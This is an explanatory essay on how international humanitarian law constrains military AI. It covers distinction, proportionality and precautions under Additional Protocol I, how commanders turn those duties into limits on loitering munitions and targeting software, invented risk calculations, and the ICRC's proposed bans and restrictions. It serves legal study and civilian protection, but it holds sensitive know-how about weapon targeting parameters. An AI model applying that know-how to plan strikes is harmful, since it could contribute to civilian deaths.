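# Legal limits on military AI: how commanders set them and what happens when conditions change during an operation

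## What the law asks of commanders who use AI

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. States wrote it in general terms, and nearly all of it before artificial intelligence reached the battlefield. The people who run an operation therefore have to turn it into operational limits, which are orders or settings that restrict where, when, against what or how their forces may use a system. Every such limit rests on assumptions about civilians, the enemy or the system itself, and those assumptions can fail during the operation.

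In a hypothetical but realistic case, a commander sends up loitering munitions at six in the morning. These are small armed aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors find something to strike. The order allows them to attack enemy supply trucks on ten kilometres of road until dusk, because overnight drone footage showed only military traffic there. By noon a town further north is emptying, and families are driving down the same road in trucks of the same make. The munitions are still within their permitted area and hours, and nobody has disobeyed the order, but its main assumption, that only military traffic uses the road, is no longer true.

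### Distinction and proportionality

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, publishes the text as the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a military radar will usually meet both conditions because of its nature. A hotel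 meets them only while troops are staying in it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives the example of a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which is a target only while the army is using it to take soldiers to the front.

People's legal status can also change during an operation. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and under Article 41, a soldier who surrenders or is incapacitated by wounds gains protection immediately. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires that a person be presumed a civilian and that a house or school be presumed not to be serving the enemy's military effort.

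Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective. Under its principle of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if it may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage. The test depends on what could be expected before the attack, so the outcome alone does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

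What counts as military advantage has long been disputed. Several states, among them Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, measure the advantage of the attack as a whole rather than of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this where strikes belong together, as when loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system, but only if the "whole" is a finite event with defined limits. For a system that may strike a dozen unrelated trucks in a day, the ICRC would weigh each strike separately.

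Article 57 is devoted to the third principle, precautions in attack. Most of its duties are also part of customary international law, the rules that come from what states generally do and accept as binding. The ICRC matches the article's duties to the customary rules as follows.

| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians and civilian objects from lawful targets | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | 1 and 7 |
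| Launch no indiscriminate attack | Article 51(4) | 11–13 |
| Launch no disproportionate attack | Article 51(5)(b) | 14 |
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Article 57(1) | 15 |
| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that limit civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Assess expected harm, and refrain if it is excessive | Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | 18 |
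| Cancel or suspend when the facts turn out otherwise | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Give effective advance warning | Article 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Among similar targets, take the least dangerous to civilians | Article 57(3) | 21 |

The right-hand column matters because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States has not joined this one. Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual* explains that the United States still regards much of the Protocol as custom, which binds members and non-members, but how much is open to dispute. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, find that state practice has made Rule 15 a customary norm, but James Schoettler notes that the American manual generally restates the US government's long-standing positions on what is custom. The manual and Rule 15 seem to differ little on verification. The Lieber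 Institute's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023) describes a July 2023 revision that added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. The US Department of Defense says the manual now also describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### Article 57, part by part

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006), written by a legal adviser at the ICRC, is the fullest guide to how these duties work in practice, but it predates current AI systems.

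The opening paragraph of the article requires constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", a wider term than "attacks". The term covers troop movements and, according to the ICRC's commentary, any other activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Quéguiner concludes that the paragraph has legal force of its own. If he is right, a headquarters must take this care when it loads data into targeting software, even before anyone has ordered a strike.

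A force must also verify its targets using the most effective means reasonably available to it, though it doesn't have to own satellites. If doubt remains, it must find out more before attacking, and if time passes between the decision and the strike, it must update what it knows. Quéguiner cites as a warning the American attempt to kill Iraqi leaders from the air in 2003, which relied partly on intercepted satellite phones. Finding a phone doesn't necessarily mean finding its owner, who may have passed it on. Any software that infers who somebody is from the signals around them has the same weakness. Quéguiner also cites Human Rights Watch's finding that American estimates of civilian harm in that war worked rather well for targets planned in advance but poorly for targets that appeared suddenly, when there was no time for a proper assessment.

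Operational limits come most directly from the duty to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and armies were setting them long before AI. In the Second World War, Allied bombers timed attacks on factories in occupied countries for days and hours when the workers were away. In 1991, American pilots were advised to attack bridges in Iraqi towns from an angle at which a bomb released too early or too late would fall into the river and not onto houses.

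Whether this duty extends to the choice of weapon is less settled. Most of the writers Quéguiner surveys leave that choice to the commander, and some object that a duty to use the most precise weapon would hold rich armies to a stricter law than poor ones. He answers that the article requires of each side only what is feasible for it, so no state has to buy precision weapons, but one that has them must use them where that is practically possible. The ICRC goes further and says the rules may require a commander to choose a non-autonomous weapon if it is a feasible alternative and would allow the attacker to reduce civilian harm.

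Those who plan or decide must then refrain from any attack they expect to be disproportionate. The duties so far all apply before the attack. The next part of the article, the duty to suspend or cancel an attack, applies once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large columns. They paused the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When they heard that the convoy mixed military and civilian vehicles, they called off all attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that it does not excuse the planners if they should have had doubts before the first attack. In the same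 campaign, a pilot who had released a guided weapon noticed a church beside his target and steered the weapon into nearby woods.

Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. A warning can lose its effect if the attack comes much later. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it would strike the Serbian television tower in Belgrade and struck it eleven days later, by which time people no longer took the threat seriously. Civilians who stay after a warning keep their legal protection, so a commander cannot set a system to treat everyone left in a zone as hostile just because leaflets went out the day before.

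Last, when several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that is least dangerous to civilians to attack. This could mean attacking transmission lines in open country rather than a telephone exchange in town.

### "Feasible", and who has to do it

Much of Article 57 depends on the word "feasible". Its accepted meaning is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The inclusion of humanitarian considerations was contested. When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, it read the word as covering circumstances relevant to the success of military operations, which seemed to allow commanders to put military interests first. It added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol, and a 1996 treaty on mines also includes them in its definition of "feasible".

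Which precautions are feasible depends on what a force has available. An army with live video of the road can look again at noon, and is legally expected to. Quéguiner holds a state responsible for negligence, but not for a mistake that happens even though the attacker took all feasible precautions. Acting on a wrong answer from software could be negligence or such a mistake, depending on what its users knew about its weaknesses and whether they had time to check the answer.

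"Those who plan or decide upon an attack" means people, and usually several of them. Commanders do not need to have seen the target. They are responsible if they make a bad decision on good intelligence, but the intelligence service is responsible if the intelligence itself is bad. The duty to suspend or cancel an attack also applies to people below them, because the article does not limit it to those who plan or decide. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver who has orders to fire on a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver may not assume that headquarters has already taken them into account. He must at least hold fire until they can leave, or ask for confirmation of the order in light of what he has seen.

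This chain does not include software. The ICRC holds that a commander can delegate technical tasks to a machine but not the judgement that an attack is lawful. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law.

### Weapons that strike by themselves and tools that advise

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It strikes whenever its sensors detect something that fits its target profile, a generalised pattern of shape, heat or radar signal. For example, the Phalanx gun on many warships has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles faster than a crew could, while an operator watches and can stop it. The definition does not depend on AI. It includes landmines but excludes drones that only fly themselves to a target someone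 has chosen.

A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a human, who decides on the attack. The American military's Maven Smart System, for instance, combines satellite images, drone video and other feeds on one screen and marks possible targets for people to assess.

The same law applies to autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, but at different moments. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must therefore judge, at activation, every strike the weapon might make across its whole area and running time, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. That reading includes the view that the attack begins at activation, which others dispute. With a decision-support system, a human decides on each attack after the machine produces its output,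 so the duties to verify and to weigh civilian harm apply anew each time. If the commander on the road had used software that listed suspicious trucks for pilots to strike, somebody would have had to check each truck before firing, and by noon a listing from six in the morning would have been old intelligence.

### Law, policy and orders

Limits on either kind of system can come from international law, national statute, military policy or orders, of which only the first two are law. International law includes treaties and custom. By statute, a parliament can make breaches of IHL a crime at home or forbid its forces something that IHL allows. Military policy, such as a defence ministry's directive on autonomous weapons, binds the people inside the organisation, and the organisation can rewrite it. Orders set the most specific limits. The best-known kind are rules of engagement, which tell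 a state's forces when and how they may use force and are often stricter than the law.

Orders are often how the law is carried out, though they are not law themselves. Suppose an order forbids strikes within 500 metres of a school. The commander may have set that limit to fulfil the duty to choose methods that spare civilians, or a minister may have wanted it for political reasons. The limit looks the same on a map either way, but its origin matters when someone proposes to change it, because the state may relax a limit set for political reasons as long as it still meets the requirements of IHL. The legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires before a state fields a weapon may attach further conditions to the weapon's use.

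Staying within an order does not guarantee that an attack is lawful either. Quéguiner reads the duty to suspend or cancel an attack as meaning that instructions given beforehand can never be definitive, and that a soldier who breaks the law cannot escape responsibility simply by pointing to them.

### What can change, and what has to stop

Three kinds of change can undo the assumptions behind a limit. One is the failure of a dependency, which is anything outside the system that it needs to work as assessed. For example, the enemy may jam or fake satellite navigation signals, a communications link may drop, or a supplier's service may go down. Another is a change in battlefield conditions, such as the families on the road or the requisitioned vehicle that goes back to its owner. In both situations, the system itself may be working exactly as its makers intended.

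The remaining kind is a decline in the system's own performance, so that it recognises targets less well than it did in testing. Dusk, bad weather or new camouflage can cause this, as can software that keeps learning after activation. The ICRC thinks such a design is likely to make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. The causes overlap in practice. For example, smoke over the road may both hide civilians from a human observer and degrade the munition's sensors.

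Each of these changes may call for a halt to the attack, to the use of the AI tool, or to both. Article 57 covers suspending or cancelling an attack but has no clause on suspending the use of a tool. A commander who finds that a targeting program has confused a bus with a troop carrier must call off that attack, but may still have good reason to trust the program elsewhere. If the program proves unreliable in general, the commander can switch it off and go on with an attack that other intelligence supports.

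A duty to stop using a bad tool has to come from other parts of the article, mainly verification and the choice of means. Later legal analysis of the 1999 air campaign gives this duty some support. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reasoned that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. Quéguiner accepts this, but he would still examine each incident, and he thinks a force must adjust precautions that have repeatedly let civilians come to harm. Neither the committee nor Quéguiner was writing about software, but their reasoning applies fairly naturally to a tool with a known error rate. It does not specify how many errors are too many.

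The distinction nearly disappears with the loitering munitions, because each one is both the tool and the attack. From noon on, the commander can spare the families only by recalling the munitions, switching them off or narrowing what they may strike, if their design allows any of that.

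## How a legal rule becomes a limit on an AI system

Before the loitering munitions took off, the commander had limited what they could strike, where and until when. Article 57 sets no distances or time limits. To turn the article into an order, the commander's staff have to work out which facts the rule depends on and which of those the weapon can sense, then restrict the weapon so that it does little damage where its sensors are inadequate. A loitering munition that seeks only armoured vehicles is slightly simpler than the one on the supply road and makes these steps easier to follow.

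### The steps from rule to order

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains why a commander cannot simply program the law into an autonomous weapon. The weapon responds to technical indicators such as shape and heat, while IHL requires value judgements, such as how much a military advantage is worth. People also set the target profile in advance, but whether a strike is lawful depends on the circumstances when it happens. Finally, users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects in order to limit them, which is hard without knowing what it will hit or when.

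The first legal question is whether the munition will strike a military objective. That depends on whether the vehicle belongs to the enemy and still serves a military purpose. The munition can measure shape and heat, but it may not be able to tell a troop carrier from an armoured ambulance built on the same hull. So the commander restricts the target profile to tracked vehicles with a gun turret, which excludes the ambulances, and restricts the area to ground where only enemy forces operate. These limits assume that nothing else there will look like a tank to the sensors. If a road crew brings in a tracked excavator, that assumption is false, and the munition cannot detect the change. Nor does either limit prevent the munition from striking a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

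The same steps lead from other legal questions to other limits.

| Legal question | Fact it depends on | What the munition can sense | Limit | Assumption | Event that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object a military objective? | Whether it is an enemy vehicle in military use | Shape and heat, but not ownership or purpose | Tracked vehicles with a turret only | Nothing civilian in the area matches the profile | A road crew brings in excavators |
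| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Who is near the vehicle | Vehicles, but not reliably people | No strikes near houses or the main road | Civilians stay where they were | A town evacuates across the fields |
| Is the target information still correct? | What has changed since the last check | Only what is in front of its sensors | Half an hour in the air | Little changes in half an hour | The enemy pulls back early and residents return |
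| Must the attack stop? | Whether new facts have come to light | Nothing that headquarters learns by other means | A person watches the video and can intervene | The link holds and the person has time to act | Jamming cuts the link |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because planners have to imagine their own plan going wrong. They can practise with *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. It describes situations on land, at sea and in the air in which a state might use an autonomous weapon. A staff can test its draft rules of engagement against these situations, but the compendium omits legal answers by design.

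### How much each limit reduces the risk

States have been discussing similar limits for years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a 2023 report in which government experts at the United Nations called for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations. The same group's negotiating draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds a limit on the number of strikes, a defined perimeter and a way to deactivate the weapon, but gives no figures for any of them.

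A final text has since replaced that draft. The group's chair reports that states adopted it by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. At the same meeting, Austria complained about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations.

A small calculation gives an idea of how much a limit can achieve. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a commander sends up several of the munitions over one area. Let r be the rate at which civilian vehicles that resemble the target profile appear, per square kilometre per hour. Let A be the area in square kilometres, T the time in hours, and q the chance that the munitions strike such a vehicle when it appears. The expected number of wrongful strikes is then

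E = r × A × T × q

and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−E).

| Plan | r | A | T | q | E | Chance of at least one wrongful strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 0.02 | 25 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Smaller area, shorter time | 0.02 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Same tight limits, road becomes an evacuation route | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Under the first plan, the munitions would meet about one civilian look-alike on average, with a one in twenty chance of striking it. The tighter limits cut that risk to a tenth of its original level. The evacuation then raises r twentyfold, which makes the risk nearly double that of the first plan, even though the munitions stay within the tighter limits throughout. A tenfold rise would have cancelled the benefit of the tighter limits.

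The formulas assume that look-alikes appear independently and at a steady rate across the area, that a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about the next more likely, and that the munitions do not run out. E counts only civilian vehicles that the munitions mistake for tanks, which is mainly a matter of distinction and verification. The formulas also leave out bystanders. Whether a strike on a real tank would kill too many people nearby is a question of proportionality and needs a separate estimate.

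Even r is hard to measure. Suppose a drone watches all 25 square kilometres for two hours and sees no look-alikes. On the same assumptions, at the usual 95% confidence level, r could still be as high as 0.06, three times the figure in the plan. Observers may also not know what to look for. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, points out that image-recognition software does not understand meaning and can make mistakes that no human would, such as taking an object for something completely different. An officer who counts the vehicles that look like tanks to him may miss others that the munition would classify as tanks.

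The target profile affects both r and q. A profile of "large, hot vehicle" would match buses and grain lorries, while "tracked, with a turret" matches far less civilian traffic. Boulanin and colleagues think a user may sometimes reasonably assume, at activation, that everything matching the profile will be a lawful target. Their examples are warships and incoming missiles, which are military objectives by nature. The user must also be reasonably certain that this will not change while the weapon operates. Some proposals would make restriction to such targets a general rule. Boulanin and colleagues would not accept the same assumption for a bridge without real-time control of the surroundings, since a bridge is a lawful target only in some circumstances.

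**Area and duration.** Both limits help the attacker verify targets and foresee civilian harm. In the formula, halving the area has the same effect as halving the time, but the effects may differ in practice. If nearly all the civilian traffic is on one road, excluding that road will protect civilians far more than cutting the same number of square kilometres elsewhere. A short flight also limits how out of date the commander's information can become. The figure for r may be accurate at take-off and badly wrong two hours later, and reducing the area does not protect against that error.

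The period a commander must plan for depends partly on when an attack begins, which is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues share the ICRC's view that it begins when the weapon is activated, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on, whether or not the sensors have detected it. They compare such a weapon to a mine, which military lawyers in a 1982 survey tended to regard as an attack once it directly endangered someone. The other view is that the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target.

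**Number of strikes.** A cap hardly affects the chance of a first mistake, but it limits how many more follow, and mistakes may well come in groups. Suppose the evacuees drive in convoys of ten identical vehicles, and the software either recognises the model as harmless or mistakes all ten for tanks. With the evacuation figures from the table, E is still 0.1, but it now means roughly a 1% chance of ten wrongful strikes instead of a 9.5% chance of at least one, and very rarely more than one. If the munitions must stop after two strikes until somebody has looked at the results, eight of the ten vehicles survive. The cap therefore gives the commander a chance to carry out the duty to suspend or cancel the attack.

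**Situations of use.** A commander can limit the weapon's use to places with no civilian traffic. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "situations in which civilians and civilian objects are not present". A force may find such a place, for example far out at sea, or try to create one with warnings and a cordon. In the formula, r is then close to zero, and the remaining limits matter much less. Once people cross the cordon, a limit that relies entirely on their absence does not protect them.

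**Supervision.** Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision seems necessary "in all but the most static and predictable" environments. A commander can set this limit by ordering that the munitions attack only while a trained person is watching their video and can stop them. A supervisor who prevents four out of five wrongful strikes would reduce q from 0.05 to 0.01, and the risk during the evacuation from 9.5% to about 2%. This assumes that the link works and the supervisor recognises the mistake in time. Because these conditions are technically difficult to meet, Boulanin and colleagues also want limits on the weapon's speed, duration and area.

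**Minimum confidence.** Recognition software commonly gives each match a confidence score, and the commander can forbid strikes below a certain score. This helps the commander meet the duty to verify targets and respect the presumption that, in case of doubt, a person or a house is civilian. A higher threshold lowers q but lets more tanks escape.

The threshold assumes a certain ratio of tanks to civilian look-alikes in the traffic. Suppose the munitions strike 90% of the tanks they meet and 5% of the look-alikes, again with invented figures. When tanks and look-alikes are equally common, about 95% of the strikes hit tanks. Once the evacuation makes look-alikes twenty times as common as tanks, only about 47% do. The threshold and the software's ability to tell the vehicles apart have not changed, but a match is now much weaker evidence that a vehicle is a tank.

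### Extra limits for tools that advise

With a decision-support system, a person decides on each attack, so the limits mainly concern what that person may rely on. Suppose the same headquarters has software that searches drone video and lists armoured vehicles for pilots to attack. Limits on target type, area and minimum confidence still make sense, but the pilots also need others.

One such limit is a maximum age for the data. IHL requires a force to update old information but doesn't say how many minutes old it can be. A reasonable figure depends on how fast the relevant fact can change. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour may be 15 kilometres away after half an hour, so its position goes out of date within minutes. A concrete bunker stays in the same place for years, but the people sheltering next to it can change much sooner. The commander may therefore need two age limits for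 a single target, one for the object and a shorter one for the civilians around it. Neither limit works if the screen shows when somebody uploaded the video instead of when the drone recorded it.

Another limit is a requirement for independent confirmation, which serves the duty to verify. If two sources are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only one time in a hundred. If the sources are two programs working from the same blurred video, the second adds little, and the chance of error may still be close to one in ten. Two programs that follow the same mobile phone would not confirm each other either. The order therefore has to specify a different kind of source, such as a pilot's own view or a report from troops on the ground.

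In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) see over-reliance on unverified output as a central danger. They cite reports from Gaza that Israeli systems designed to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because of technical inaccuracy. They did not investigate this themselves.

Assaad and Dorsey also argue that two of these systems, Lavender and Gospel, could in principle pass a legal review. They see the problem less in the systems' design than in how many targets the systems produce and how quickly. This supports limiting the number of recommendations, as a commander would limit the number of strikes by an autonomous weapon. An officer who receives 60 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has ten minutes for each. With 600, the officer has one minute for each, and an order to confirm every target independently is no longer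 realistic.

Finally, an order can bar certain uses of a tool. Assaad and Dorsey describe how the American Project Maven, now the Maven Smart System, began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it. An assessment of the original use would not necessarily cover the new one, so they think such a change calls for a new legal review. In the munition commander's headquarters, the order might allow the software to find armoured vehicles but forbid its use for picking out individual people. It might also forbid treating the software's output as a proportionality assessment. Assaad and Dorsey say that developers rarely build safeguards for such assessments into these systems, and doubt that doing so is technically possible.

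### Numbers and legal judgement

Many lawyers distrust this kind of arithmetic. Defina holds that IHL requires people to make value judgements about the particular situation, and that numbers or technical indicators cannot replace those judgements. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, collects similar views. The American Law of War Manual warns that a decision on whether civilian harm is excessive may not lend itself to quantitative analysis, because it often compares unlike things. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, likens civilian casualties and military advantage to apples and oranges.

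Even a single fixed ceiling on civilian losses is disputed. The ICRC has suggested that an absolute limit applies, however great the military advantage of an attack. Critics reply that the treaty prohibits "excessive" losses and that the ICRC is reading the word as "extensive".

Vestner, a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and a reserve legal adviser to the Swiss armed forces, expects armies to use numbers anyway. Software needs exact parameters, so an army that gives it part of the task has to choose some. To deal with doubt about a target, he suggests that an army might require 80% certainty that an object is contributing to military action. The figure could vary with the situation but never fall below 50%, because the uncertainty would then be greater than the certainty. He would even allow a number for feasibility. A commander might treat a precaution as not feasible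 if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and would cause a serious military disadvantage.

These figures are illustrations, and the Protocol does not say how much certainty an attacker needs. The 50% floor is also very low. If the software's confidence is accurate, a force that strikes at 51% will be wrong almost half the time, and few people would say there was no doubt in such a case. At 80% it will be wrong one time in five, and a one in five chance of saving a family may still be worth acting on.

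Vestner treats doubt as the easier case because the vehicle either is a tank or isn't, so it makes sense to ask how probable that is, even if nobody has a good answer. Proportionality is harder because it compares human lives with military gains. Armies already estimate the harm to civilians through a routine method called collateral damage estimation. Planners use computer models and past data to predict how many civilians an attack might kill or injure, and the commander then decides whether that is acceptable.

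Vestner also describes a computational model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that makes the comparison itself. The model assigns numerical weights to civilian life, civilian objects and various kinds of military advantage, including ground gained and damage to enemy morale, and combines them with probabilities. Vestner presents it as clear evidence that software can make judgements about what is "excessive" more objective. But somebody has to choose the weights before the model can calculate a result. This moves the value judgement from the commander at the time of the attack to whoever set the weights, perhaps months earlier and without any knowledge of this road.

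The objection is therefore strong against using a formula to decide whether harm is excessive, but much weaker against estimating E. IHL sets no numerical threshold for wrongful strikes, so the table can't show whether a 0.5% risk is lawful. The same risk may be acceptable to stop tanks shelling a town but unacceptable to destroy tanks parked far behind the front. The risk also grows over a campaign. If a force flies a hundred such missions, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 39%.

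The estimate is most useful for comparing plans. The duty to choose methods that spare civilians does not require anyone to decide how much risk is tolerable in the abstract. If a smaller area and shorter flight are feasible and would achieve the same military result at a tenth of the risk, the commander should choose them. The staff can also use the calculation to decide what to monitor, which in this example is the traffic on the road, because a change in r can cancel out the entire reduction in risk from the other limits.

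Vestner thinks it plausible that a standard of statistical certainty will replace that of a reasonable commander acting in good faith, even for decisions made without AI. He admits that states may prefer vague rules because they leave more room for manoeuvre. Even if he is right about what armies will do, a number chosen for software may still not satisfy the law.

### When no limit is enough

Sometimes these steps produce no usable limit. If the armoured vehicles are parked in a crowded town, civilians may move in and out of range faster than the munitions can find a target, so even a short flight would be too long. Boulanin and colleagues think that in such places a user cannot foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone and must compensate with tighter limits and real-time supervision. If jamming also prevents supervision, the commander must prohibit this use of the munitions and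 either choose another weapon or not attack the vehicles. The same applies if nobody can sensibly estimate r or q.

That prohibition covers one use of the munitions, which may still be lawful over open country. Other prohibitions cover the system itself. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) conclude in a SIPRI report that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody can sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects, and unlawful if nobody can limit them as IHL requires. They add that investigators must be able to trace the effects back to the people responsible. A munition that kept adjusting its own target profile after take-off could fail the foreseeability test, because the q that engineers had measured would no longer describe it.

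The GGE on LAWS draft includes both kinds of prohibition. It bans the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, and it also bans any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit in the circumstances. Better information or a quieter battlefield can lift the second ban, but the first applies until someone changes the weapon's design.

Experts disagree about how far better technology could shorten the list. Boulanin and colleagues describe a 2019 workshop where some participants argued that more sophisticated weapons would need less control by their users during an attack. Others held that IHL requires people to make judgements of context and value however good the weapon is. Both groups accepted that users must at least control the weapon's settings and surroundings and have some way to supervise it.

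The disagreement is sharpest over weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban outright. Vestner cites trials in which software identified signs of surrender, and he thinks a machine can learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag. But a soldier who is protected because of severe wounds may be unable to signal at all.

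## The case for limits fixed by international rules

Each state now largely decides for itself whether its munitions may attack people whose wounds or surrender the munitions cannot detect. The ICRC has argued since 2021 that a treaty should settle this for all states. Human Rights Watch, the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and a growing number of states, including Austria and Brazil, agree. They want binding rules that forbid some autonomous weapons and put outer limits on the rest. Commanders would still set their own limits for each operation within these outer limits.

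### From an unknown target to strict constraints

The ICRC's argument of October 2025 builds on its view that users of an autonomous weapon, who do not know exactly what it will strike, must judge every possible strike when they activate it. A weapon that roams freely has far too many possible strikes for users to think through. The ICRC concludes that users can make this judgment only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings reduce the number of possible outcomes.

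The most important constraint is on the type of target. The ICRC would allow only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. An enemy submarine meets this condition, and a weapon that searches for its sonar signature, shape and course is unlikely to confuse it with a merchant ship. The condition rules out a truck that soldiers have borrowed, and the ICRC warns that a weapon meant for such trucks could easily strike similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Nearly the same thing threatened to happen on the supply road. On this view, the commander made the mistake at six in the morning, when the munitions took off, and not at noon.

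People's status changes fastest of all. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. A white flag is ambiguous too, because Belgium and France treat it as surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses his protection if he means to help the enemy, but not if he only means to sell them. IHL forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC adds that a swarm of weapons unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers might leave none.

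All of this assumes that the user can predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose software is too opaque to allow this is like firing blind. War makes prediction harder because the enemy will try to hack, deceive or hide from the weapon.

A standard of "every possible strike" would rule out almost any weapon if taken literally, since anything can malfunction. The ICRC softens it by requiring users to allow only for reasonably foreseeable changes and to predict the weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. How much certainty is reasonable remains open, as it does under existing law. The argument is therefore better at showing that some constraints are necessary than at showing how strict they should be.

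### Two bans and five restrictions

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable ones, whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, either because of their design or because of how and where someone uses them;
- those that someone designs or uses to target people directly.

Some of the reasons for the second ban concern risks beyond the battlefield. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), police forces might use such weapons, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them. A commander's order does not address either risk, but a ban on development might.

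Weapons that escape both bans would face restrictions. They could

- strike only military objectives by nature;
- operate only for a limited time and in a limited area;
- make only a limited number of strikes;
- operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- operate, as far as feasible, only while a person can supervise them effectively and switch them off in time.

If such supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC would require an effective mechanism that destroys the weapon or makes it harmless. It also calls for a backup that ends the weapon's ability to strike by itself once the weapon no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched. The ICRC does not accept the mechanism as a replacement for other precautions.

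Stop Killer Robots asks for much the same. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on all others.

The restrictions are close to how armies already use most autonomous weapons. The ICRC finds that armies generally aim them at missiles, radars and warships, usually in places without civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor. Many of the weapons are stationary. This suggests that armies could live with the rules. A sceptic could reply that armies have managed without a treaty, but the ICRC says practice is changing, with growing interest in swarms, loitering munitions and a wider range of targets. Human Rights Watch also cites a growing number of reports that forces are already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

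### Mines, cluster munitions and the loss of control

A mine that explodes on contact is a very simple autonomous weapon, so the ICRC looks for precedents in the treaties on mines and similar weapons. Some of these treaties contain the kind of figures that the current proposals lack.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 restricts the use of sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. Its first article requires unanchored mines to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention also forbids laying these mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept merchant shipping.

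States set more detailed rules for landmines in 1996, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, is also where states now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol's technical annex covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup, typically a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

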